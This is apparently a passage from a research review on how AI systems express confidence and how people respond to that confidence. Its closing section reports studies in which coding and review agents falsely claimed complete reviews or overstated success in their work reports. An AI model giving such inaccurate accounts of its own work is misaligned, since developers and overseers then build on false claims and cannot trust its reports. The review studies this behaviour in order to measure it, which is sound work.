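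The model's average confidence when it used a given hedge predicted its confidence in new sentences with that hedge fairly well within one set of questions, but less well in other sets. For GPT-5, the prediction was off by an average of 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) when the questions came from the same set, and by 0.26 when they came from another. Someone who had learned what GPT-5's "probably" meant in one kind of work could easily misread it in another. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 0.08 and 0.12. But its hedges were stable partly because they all went with similar levels of confidence, which also meant they conveyed little about how sure the model was.

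Most models ranked their hedges in a similar order from task to task, but much of that agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out sentences with no hedge, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. People can probably learn more from whether these two models hedge than from which hedge they use.

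When a model hedges, its wording may also give people quite the wrong idea of how likely it is to be right. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, gathered human ratings of 115 phrases from earlier psychological studies, then used a set of science questions to calculate which value for each phrase would best predict whether GPT-4o's answers were right.

| Phrase | What it means to people | Value that fits GPT-4o's answers |
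|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

By these figures, GPT-4o was more reliable when it wrote "I think" than when it wrote "almost certain". The exact values are weak evidence, because they come from one older model and only 300 training questions. Several unrelated phrases also share the same value, which suggests that the method had few examples of each. The general mismatch between GPT-4o's wording and its reliability is easier to believe, because reading its hedges as people do gave an AUROC of 0.41, worse than chance, on a set of school mathematics problems.

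No single way of translating confidence into words would suit every reader. Tao and colleagues note that one person could reasonably take "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence and another 70%.

### Training models to state their confidence

The standard way of training a model to reason rewards it only when its final answer is right. A lucky guess earns as much as real knowledge, and a confident mistake is penalized no more than a hesitant one. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model also state its confidence, and subtracted from its reward the squared gap between that confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). A wrong answer then loses 0.81 points at 90% confidence but only 0.09 at 30%. This is one of a family of scoring rules that reward a model for stating its confidence honestly.

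They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on questions that require several facts, sometimes with the relevant passages missing. They then tested it on similar ones and on six other sets of questions.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on other sets | AUROC on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
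| Reward for right answers and honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The new reward almost eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with hardly any loss of accuracy. On the other question sets, ordinary training made calibration worse than before any training. The new reward halved the original error on those sets to 0.21, which is still large. It also improved discrimination, and almost all of that improvement carried over to the other sets.

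Later work has tried to get more out of such training. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, found that models trained to write their confidence as a number use only a handful of values, so many right and wrong answers share the same one. Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens, H and L, and takes confidence from their relative probability:

confidence = P(H) ÷ (P(H) + P(L))

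CREDO's confidence score can take any value between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly. Across mathematics and programming problems, CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared. The score never appears in the model's text, so the surrounding software has to show it to people. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead has the model state its confidence in words and figures, and trains it on the confidence it states during its reasoning as well as in its answer.

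### Confidence over many steps

An agent that repairs a program or books a trip may take dozens of steps, and its confidence in each one doesn't determine its chance of finishing the job. Lin and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps, and the agent correctly gives each a 50% chance of success. Multiplying gives 25% for the whole task, but the true figure is 50% if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other needs tails.

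They also tested agents built on four models, on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over all stages of a task hid overconfidence that appeared late, when a person may have the least chance to undo the damage.

### When a robot should ask

Even a reliable warning of low confidence doesn't show what would help. According to Lin and colleagues, the agent should ask the user when a request is ambiguous, and search or let someone else take over when it is missing a fact. If a tool gives unreliable results, the agent should repeat the query or check another source.

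Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, designed a system called KnowNo that mainly deals with ambiguity. Suppose someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. The robot then goes through four steps:

1. A language model writes four possible next actions, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
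2. The model picks from the lettered list, and the probability of each letter serves as its confidence in that option.
3. The robot keeps every option whose confidence reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

The question is itself a signal. It shows the person that the robot is unsure and also which actions it is considering.

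The threshold comes from a method called conformal prediction. The designer collects N past cases and labels the right action in each. Case i gets a score κ_i, which is 1 minus the confidence that the model gave to the right action, so a high score means the model thought the right action unlikely. The designer also chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. The cut-off q̂ is then

q̂ = the ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ ÷ N quantile of κ_1, …, κ_N

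q̂ is the score in position ⌈(N + 1)(1 − ε)⌉ when the scores are sorted from lowest to highest, where the half-brackets mean "round up". The robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q̂.

With nine past cases and a failure rate of 20%, the position is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. If the eighth-lowest score is 0.7, the robot keeps options with a confidence of at least 0.3. If the model gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, the robot keeps both, so it asks. If the figures were 0.85 and 0.10, it would keep only the plastic bowl and put it in without asking.

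The actions the robot keeps are guaranteed to include the right one with a probability of at least 1 − ε. If the new case and the nine old ones all come at random from the same source, the new score is equally likely to take any of the ten places when the scores are ranked. It therefore has at least an eight in ten chance of being no higher than the eighth-lowest old score, in which case the robot keeps the right action. This holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. But the calculation assumes that the nine old cases are also drawn afresh each time, so Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and adjusted the threshold to make the guarantee hold for at least 99% of samples of old cases.

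In an office kitchen, a robot using KnowNo had a target of choosing the right plan in 85% of trials. It did so in 87% and asked for help in 67%. Without help, the robot was right in 62%. In a separate test without the physical robot, KnowNo ran on GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. KnowNo still chose the right plan in 87% of trials, but it asked for help in 86%. When the cases used for calibration match those the robot later faces, a poor confidence signal takes up more of people's time but doesn't reduce accuracy.

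For tasks with several steps, KnowNo gives each past case one score, based on the model's lowest confidence in the right action at any step, instead of multiplying confidence across steps. In a food-sorting task with a target of 75%, the robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help. But it asked a question in 92% of trials, which could become tiresome in a shared job.

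The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same source as those used for calibration. A robot calibrated in one kitchen has no guarantee in another where people phrase requests differently or own different bowls. Even in the same kitchen, the guarantee is an average across requests, so the robot could meet its target while failing at most requests of a rare kind. The guarantee also covers only the robot's choice of action, and the robot can fail to carry out a correct plan. In the office kitchen, it had the right plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%. The guarantee also requires the person to answer the robot's questions correctly.

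Later systems have addressed some of these problems. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold and the robot asks fewer questions. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) applies conformal prediction to a model that checks a robot's possible actions using images and text. The robot then decides whether to act, ask for clarification or learn something new. Both systems still need calibration cases that resemble the robot's later work.

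### What questions do to the person who answers them

Clarifying questions can also make people check an agent's work less carefully, as Zheng and colleagues found in their experiment with everyday decisions. In the figures below, "faulty" means that an answer broke one of the stated requirements.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Sound answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
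| Average time spent reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The assistant's questions made people more willing to accept its answers, by about the same amount whether the answers were sound or faulty, so people were about as good at telling the two apart as before. Some of the increase was reasonable, because the assistant had adapted its answers to what people told it, and the share of answers they wanted to change for reasons of taste fell from 19% to 11%.

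After answering the assistant's questions, people accepted 60% of faulty answers when the mistake was in a part of the decision it had asked about, compared with 43% when the mistake was elsewhere. They also identified the mistake less often (23% of cases versus 37%). Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question can make an issue feel settled, or that people skim a paragraph once they see that it reflects their choice. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

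Every mistake in the study broke a requirement that participants could see on the screen, and none contradicted the preferences they had just given. Other kinds of mistakes might have a different effect. Participants also did not have to live with the lock or apartment they chose, and might have checked more carefully if they had.

Zheng and colleagues recommend that assistants run extra checks on the parts of an answer they have asked about, and show people which requirements they have checked and which assumptions remain. They warn that simply marking a topic as covered could strengthen the impression that it needs no further review.

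## How do people respond when an AI states its confidence?

People accept an answer less often when the AI hedges and more often when it sounds sure, whether or not the answer is right. Stated confidence therefore helps them only if the AI is less confident when it is wrong and they can do something about a doubtful answer. When an AI doesn't state its confidence, people tend to overestimate how often it is right.

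### What people infer from an ordinary answer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared how sure language models were of their answers with how sure readers were. They took each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities. They then showed 301 participants 40 questions each, with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on subjects such as physics and history, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions covering a wide range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

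In the first experiment, participants saw the models' ordinary explanations. The table shows how well each kind of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC, where 0.5 is chance).

| Model | Model's internal confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' internal confidence predicted fairly well which answers were wrong, but hardly any of that information reached readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also overestimated the models' accuracy. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject judged the answers no better than anyone else.

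In the second experiment, the models wrote that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, at three different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. The briefest version, about nine words, gave only the answer and the statement of confidence. Participants had more confidence in answers with longer explanations, but the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest version). Steyvers and colleagues suspect that training contributes to the problem, because companies train models on human preferences and people prefer long, detailed explanations, but they did not test this explanation.

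They also estimated what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal confidence. They kept only the ratings from people who had happened to see a matching version, such as "not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In these ratings, people's confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than it had with ordinary explanations. But nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence, so the results don't show whether people would learn to rely on such wording or start to ignore it.

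Matched wording did not improve participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions. They could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know a better one. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, and the model's answer would have been right 39% of the time.

### The effect of "I'm not sure"

A hedge can greatly change people's decisions when they have little other information. In a simulated trivia task, *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% for "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, so each probably comes from about 25 judgements, and the gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be due to chance.

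*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges in fuller answers. Its 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine, using any sources they liked. Most also saw replies from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on half the questions. Two groups saw hedges in half of the replies. One group's hedges were in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...", and the other's were impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...". The experimenters chose at random which replies to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether the answer was wrong.

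People who saw first-person hedges were less confident in the AI's answers and agreed with them less often than people who saw no hedges. They also gave more correct answers. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) write in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* that hedging did not improve accuracy in this experiment, but Kim and colleagues found higher accuracy with first-person hedges.

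The random hedges improved people's accuracy even though they couldn't show which answers were wrong. Because the AI was right on half of the questions, accuracy could rise only if people's acceptance of wrong answers fell by more than their acceptance of right ones. People presumably used their own knowledge or other sources to identify wrong answers. Based on an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues also attribute the gain to reduced over-reliance.

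The same random hedges could lower people's accuracy if the AI were right more often. If it were right 90% of the time, there would be nine right answers that people might reject for every wrong one they could avoid. The hedges would then improve accuracy only if acceptance fell more than nine times as much, in percentage points, for wrong answers as for right ones.

### Well-aimed and badly aimed hedges

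Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley studied hedges that do depend on whether the AI is wrong. They used recordings of a puzzle that a person and an AI had solved together. The person, called the Helper, could see a target pattern of four pieces. The AI, called the Worker, could see 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target. The Helper had to describe each piece and say where it went. An instruction such as "place the pink spiral piece at the top left" could seem clear to the Helper but match two of the Worker's pieces.

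The researchers first looked at whether the AI's confidence was a good guide to whether it had the right piece. GPT-4.1 placed the right piece in 53% of 554 turns, but its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%. When the researchers separately asked it to spread its confidence over all the available pieces, it gave the chosen piece an average of 55%. These stated confidences were much better calibrated, but only moderately good at separating right placements from wrong ones (AUROC 0.65).

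They measured the AI's uncertainty about a placement by the entropy of this spread:

H = −Σ p_i ln p_i

Here p_i is the model's confidence in piece i. The entropy is 0 when all the confidence is in one piece and about 3.2 when it is divided equally among 24. Entropy rose as instructions became vaguer, as a partner would want. It hardly rose when the researchers added pieces that looked like the target, even though these raised the error rate from 19% to 50%. A model that sees two matching pieces should divide its confidence between them, but this one often moved most of its confidence to a look-alike and was nearly as sure of the wrong piece as it had been of the right one.

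The models also rarely expressed doubt. When they saw the puzzle as an image, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were reasonably well aimed, since it asked on 22% of the turns where the Worker in the recording had chosen the wrong piece and 11% of the turns where the Worker had chosen correctly. The other two models asked too rarely to show a pattern.

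Poelitz and colleagues then had 210 people take the Helper's point of view and judge recorded turns. The Worker had got only 36% of these turns right. Participants rated how confident the Worker sounded and said whether they would accept the placement, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each of five groups saw a different version of the same turns.

| What participants saw | Right placements accepted | Wrong placements accepted | How confident the Worker sounded (0–100) |
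|---|---|---|---|
| The Worker's default message | 79% | 78% | 86 |
| Default message and a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% | 86 |
| The same, with well-aimed hedges | 74% | 36% | 59 |
| The same, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 57 |
| Default message and a view of the Worker's board | 65% | 30% | 83 |

With only the default message, people couldn't tell right placements from wrong ones. The Worker often repeated the Helper's vague words, which didn't show which piece it had chosen. A precise description let people compare the chosen piece with the one they wanted. It didn't change how confident the Worker sounded, but it reduced how often people accepted wrong placements by 21 percentage points.

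Adding hedges to the descriptions of about half the wrong placements, and none of the right ones, reduced it by another 21 points. People then judged placements about as well as those who could see the board. But the experimenters added the hedges themselves, knowing which placements were wrong. The result shows how much hedges could help if an agent detected its own errors, which GPT-4.1 usually didn't.

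A real agent would have to use its own uncertainty to decide when to hedge. In the fourth version, the Worker hedged whenever its entropy was above 1.34, slightly less than the entropy of an even split between four pieces. Of the placements it hedged, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all placements, so hedging at random would have done almost as well. When the Worker hedged a correct placement, people accepted it 49% of the time, compared with 87% when they saw the same description without a hedge. They also accepted slightly more of the wrong placements that the Worker had not hedged (62% against 56%), perhaps because they took the absence of a hedge as a sign that the placement was right.

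People were significantly worse at telling right placements from wrong ones with the model's own hedges than with the well-aimed ones. They also did worse than people who saw only the descriptions, but that difference could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't show that the model's own hedges were worse than none. Participants also judged recordings, so their choices couldn't affect what happened. In a live puzzle, a Helper could have responded to a hedge with a better description and seen what the Worker did next.

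### Labels, percentages and shaded words

One hedge or percentage for a whole answer can't show which part of it is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested showing uncertainty at three levels of detail. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, with answers from a language model that was right on half of them. One group saw a single bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, each with its own uncertainty. A third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and a fourth saw no information about uncertainty. Participants could check the answers by following links or searching the web.

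None of the displays made people significantly more accurate, and all four groups were right between 62% and 66% of the time. The displays did change how people worked, though not always helpfully.

- Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong.
- The diagram made people less likely to click a link (32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no uncertainty) or search the web (25% against 34%). One participant saw no need to check because the AI seemed to have summarized everything important.
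- The diagram and the single bar made people less confident in their own answers, but neither changed how often they agreed with the AI.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the level of detail, because the three displays also looked very different and used different kinds of figures. The shading used token probabilities, which partly reflect the choice of wording, while the other two used figures that the model generated when prompted. The diagram's effect on checking is still worrying, because the diagram shows only the model's own estimate of where it is uncertain, and people seem to have used it in place of outside evidence.

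People disagree about what a confidence figure means. Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026). Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. Several switched between meanings in the same interview. Someone who reads "85% confident" as "already checked" has little reason to check again, even if the figure is perfectly calibrated.

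In a survey of 1,000 American users, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health or medical advice. But asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked near the bottom of the ways they checked answers. Most looked for more information online or reviewed the sources.

Warren and colleagues showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some answers were right and some wrong. Most indicated high or low confidence with a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence alongside some sources. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and of low-confidence answers at 3.62. They also rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62, so confidence and correctness had similarly small effects on the ratings.

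These effects are much smaller than the range from 4% to 96% in *Relying on the Unreliable*. People in that study had only a phrase to judge by, while Warren's participants had a full answer, whose fluent wording and detail may have mattered more than a small label underneath it. The experiments also measured different things, and a person may rate two answers almost equally but act on only one.

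### Hedges in real conversations

In experiments, people are shown a confidence signal and asked to make a decision, but in ordinary use they can ignore the signal. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, using a language model to classify each user's next message. When an answer contained a checkable claim or recommendation, 71% of replies continued the conversation without questioning the answer. The rest either checked it, with a question such as "Are you sure?", or challenged it with a correction.

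Hedging made little difference to how people responded. After an answer with uncertain wording, people were about 10% more likely to check rather than carry on, and about 4% more likely to challenge rather than carry on. In technical help, uncertain wording went with 8% more checking and 14% less challenging, perhaps because a hedge there leads people to ask what to try next.

The wording may not have caused these associations. Difficult questions may make the AI hedge more and the user doubt more. The records also can't show whether someone checked an answer elsewhere, and only one human coder validated the classifier. But a large effect of hedging on how people responded in conversation would probably have shown up in a collection this size. Scrutiny varied much more between conversations. Among those with at least five relevant exchanges, the tenth with the most scrutiny contained a check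 or challenge in at least 71% of exchanges.

Biswas and Lin also found that AI answers often imply support without providing it. About 32% of the answers contained a phrase that appealed to research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. The software that detected these phrases made many mistakes, but even after allowing for those mistakes, the phrases were at least ten times as common as web addresses.

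### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

People can also judge an AI by how often it has been right. Poelitz and colleagues report that in a 2022 study by Rechkemmer and Yin, an AI's stated confidence affected whether people believed its answers, but its observed accuracy had a stronger effect on whether they accepted those answers. Similarly, in Warren's study, once participants learned whether the chatbot's answer was correct, the type of confidence or source display no longer affected their trust, while correctness had a very large effect. However, wrong answers reduced trust somewhat more when the chatbot had expressed high confidence.

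It makes sense to give an AI's past accuracy more weight than its stated confidence, but people can judge its accuracy only if they find out whether its answers were right. Someone who uses an AI for questions they can't answer themselves may never learn which answers were wrong. Past accuracy is also an average, so it doesn't show which individual answers to doubt.

An AI can give a more specific record by reporting its accuracy on similar cases. Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Predictions*, built an AI that did this. It used details such as age, education and job to predict whether a person earned more than $80,000 a year, and was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a decision tree, a simpler program, on the AI's successes and mistakes to sort people into groups by their characteristics. The AI could then report its accuracy for each group, such as 82.5% "for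 similar individuals".

Each of the 272 participants made 40 predictions and learned after each one whether it was correct.

| Help from the AI | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Recommendation | 79.0% |
| Recommendation and the AI's overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Recommendation and its confidence in this case | 82.5% |
| Recommendation, overall accuracy and accuracy in similar cases | 81.5% |

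Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. Information about the individual case helped, but telling people the AI's overall accuracy added almost nothing.

Both kinds of figure could help or mislead people. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers arranged for its figures to be low in four of these and misleadingly high in the other four. The next table compares the odds that people who saw the figures followed the AI with the odds for people who saw only its recommendation. A value of 2 means the odds were twice as high.

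| Case | With stated confidence | With accuracy in similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 2.1 | 2.2 |
| AI wrong, figure high | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| AI wrong, figure low | 0.6 | 0.6 |

People rejected more bad advice when the figure was low, and accepted more when it was misleadingly high. Behzad and colleagues conclude that reporting accuracy in similar cases calibrated trust slightly better than reporting confidence, but the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. The experiment was also a limited test of an AI that explains its weaknesses. Participants saw only a percentage, because the researchers worried that showing the decision tree would overwhelm them. Participants never learned what kinds of people the AI tended to get wrong, which might have helped them more.

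Participants had an advantage over those in the study by Steyvers and colleagues because they were nearly as accurate as the AI when working alone. When the AI seemed unsure, they could often do better themselves. Poelitz and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which showing the AI's confidence led people to follow it more when it was sure. Their decisions didn't improve, however, because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

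### Exaggerated confidence

People may not use an AI's stated confidence well even when it is accurate. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people made better final predictions when the advice they saw was more confident than it should have been. This complicates the usual view, set out in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), that an AI should report its confidence accurately so that people can match their trust to it.

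Participants did one of four tasks, such as dating a painting or spotting sarcasm in an online comment. They marked their answer on a sliding scale between two options, where a position nearer either end meant more confidence. They then saw advice marked on the same scale and could adjust their answer. The advice was presented as coming from an AI, but the researchers had made it by averaging earlier participants' answers. It was right about 80% of the time and fairly well calibrated.

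With the calibrated advice, people's accuracy rose from between 64% and 73%, depending on the task, to between 74% and 77%. They would have done better by always following the advice, but about half the time they didn't change their answer at all. The researchers used these responses to train a model of how people react to advice, and then searched for the exaggeration that would produce the most accurate final answers. They adjusted the advice with this formula:

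shown confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(αL + β))), where L = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

Here p is the original confidence in the recommended answer. If α is 1 and β is 0, the confidence doesn't change. If both are 1, advice with 60% confidence appears as 80%, and 90% appears as 96%. The formula never changes which answer the AI recommends. It also keeps the advice in the same order from least to most confident, so it worsens calibration without affecting discrimination.

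In tests with hundreds of new participants, the exaggerated advice improved people's final predictions, which the researchers scored on both accuracy and confidence. This is likely because people had been giving good advice too little weight, and the exaggeration made up for it. People relied on the AI more even though its trustworthiness had not changed, which helped in this setting.

An obvious objection to Vodrahalli and colleagues' method is that it makes the AI dishonest. They agree that it can mislead people and say it isn't suitable for practical use. They offer it as evidence that designers should consider how people respond to confidence.

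Exaggerating an AI's confidence also has practical problems. Participants received no feedback on individual questions, so they could not discover that the advice was overconfident. Colleagues who work with an agent for months might discover it, and would then have reason to discount everything the agent said about its confidence. Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, and it helps only people who would otherwise rely on the AI too little. Steyvers's participants already had too much confidence in language models, so a similar method might recommend understating the AI's confidence to them.

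Designers can adapt a signal to its audience without misleading anyone. If readers take "likely" to mean about 66%, an agent can inform them accurately by using the word for answers with a 66% chance of being right. Reporting 60% confidence as 80% would mislead them, even if it led them to make better decisions.

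## Do AI agents report their own work accurately?

AI agents often report their own work inaccurately. In tests on long reviews, most agents that left part of the job undone either claimed to have finished it or didn't mention the gap. In real software projects, more than a third of the ag work reports that researchers checked contained a claim that was false or unsupported by the agent's records. Software can catch many of these claims, and training can make models more likely to admit shortfalls, but researchers still know little about how either affects people's trust.

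A work report is an agent's account of what it did and achieved. An agent may be unable to tell whether its answer to a medical question is right, but its records show which files it opened and which commands it ran. An overclaim is a report of work that, according to those records, the agent did not do.

### Why colleagues depend on the report

Developers increasingly give tasks to coding agents, which edit files and run commands on their own, and come back later to read what the agents did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that the report then becomes the main account of the work. Other agents depend on it too, because an agent that resumes a long task in a new session works from the notes the last one left. If a developer accepts a false claim, later work may build on it without anyone rechecking it.

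Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from one large technology company. The developers planned with their agents, watched them work and reviewed the results, but aimed for efficient oversight and accepted that it would be imperfect. Some found the agents' code hard to review and treated passing tests as a guarantee that it was correct.

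### Reviews that agents did not finish

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a set of tests, OverclaimBench, to compare agents' reports with their actions. Each of its five tasks asks an agent to review a folder of files, write a one-page brief and explain how it scoped the review. The agents had to:

- look for security risks in a billing service (100 files)
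- review the configuration of a cloud system (100 files)
- decide whether a payments service was ready for release (221 files)
- vet a collection of mathematical proofs (240 files)
- plan a software team's next round of work (519 files)

Whenever an agent opens or searches a file, the software records the text returned. Smyth and colleagues counted a file as touched if the agent received at least one line that appeared in no other file. This test is lenient, because an agent that saw one such line from each file would pass. Lines read by subagents, the helpers to which an agent can delegate work, also counted.

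The researchers planted between one and four defects in each folder, then ran 12 models 20 times on each task. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. A language model then compared each report with the list of untouched files.

| What happened | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent touched every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Agent left files untouched and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
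| Agent left files untouched and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Agent left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the report falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the untouched files. By these figures, when a report mentioned no untouched files, the agent had touched every file only 37% of the time.

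Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. Unread files probably explain much of this, because agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the evidence and only 1.8% of the others. The exact ratio is less certain because it pools tasks of unequal difficulty. Pooling also affects the result for agents that admitted a gap. Their readers knew there was more to check, but these agents missed the most defects, partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where defects were hardest to spot.

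Some of the false claims were extreme. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read them all in full. Other claims were true but misleading. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but compiling a file doesn't show the agent its contents, and it had never opened 85 of them. In another run, Claude Opus 5 listed the 74 proofs it had read line by line and warned that the unread ones were the main gap in its report.

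Claude Opus 5 gave a misleading report in 59% of its incomplete runs, the lowest share of any model, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 96%, the highest. Grok 4.6 usually did not mention gaps in its work, whereas Opus 5 either admitted them or falsely claimed a complete review.

In 17.8% of the runs where the agent touched every file, it had still read less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues also gave a model a single defective proof to sign off. In some runs it approved the proof, restated the faulty step in a corrected form and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. OverclaimBench doesn't count such cases as overclaims, so its rates leave out some inaccurate reports.

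### Delegating the reading

In a second experiment, Smyth and colleagues required six of the models to use subagents in half of the runs and forbade subagents in the other half. The last row is calculated from their figures.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
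| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

Delegation made the reviews more thorough, so fewer reports were misleading. But when a review was incomplete, the agent was less likely to disclose it. This drop in disclosure came from the Claude models, since the GPT models almost never reported a gap with or without delegation. One possible reason is that the lead agent repeats what its subagents tell it. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic has acknowledged that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. More capable models in the two families were no better at disclosing gaps.

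These rates come from tasks designed to be demanding. Simpler folders did not reliably produce overclaims, and the researchers refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made that model look worse. Agents that left a gap unmentioned may not all have misled their readers, since a targeted search can be a sensible way to review a large folder. Even if those cases are not counted, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 52.8% of incomplete runs. When the language model that judged the runs assessed each incomplete one eight more times, it gave the same verdict every time for 91% of them.

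### Reports from real projects

Yang and colleagues looked for unfaithful claims in conversations between developers and coding agents in public software projects. An unfaithful claim is any false or unsupported statement by an agent about its own actions or results, so the category is broader than overclaims.

In one conversation, a user asked an agent to repair a database because a program kept failing with errors about missing tables. The agent added code to create the tables at startup and assured the user that they would now exist before other parts of the program needed them. But the user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user challenged it, the agent looked again at the routine that was supposed to create the tables and found that it discarded every block of database commands because each block began with a comment.

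Yang and colleagues collected cases like this, in which a user challenged an agent's claim and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They classified 339 such claims by type, placing some in more than one category.

| Kind of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent raised a search limit from 100 to 20,000 and promised that the user would see every result, but the search page still asked for 100. |
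| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were ten. |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent said that a tool never prints its closing message in trial runs, but the user had a trial run that contained it. |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check on the old one. |

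Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three turns and 5.6 minutes, because a few long cases raised the averages. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions. The broken software itself may explain part of that difference.

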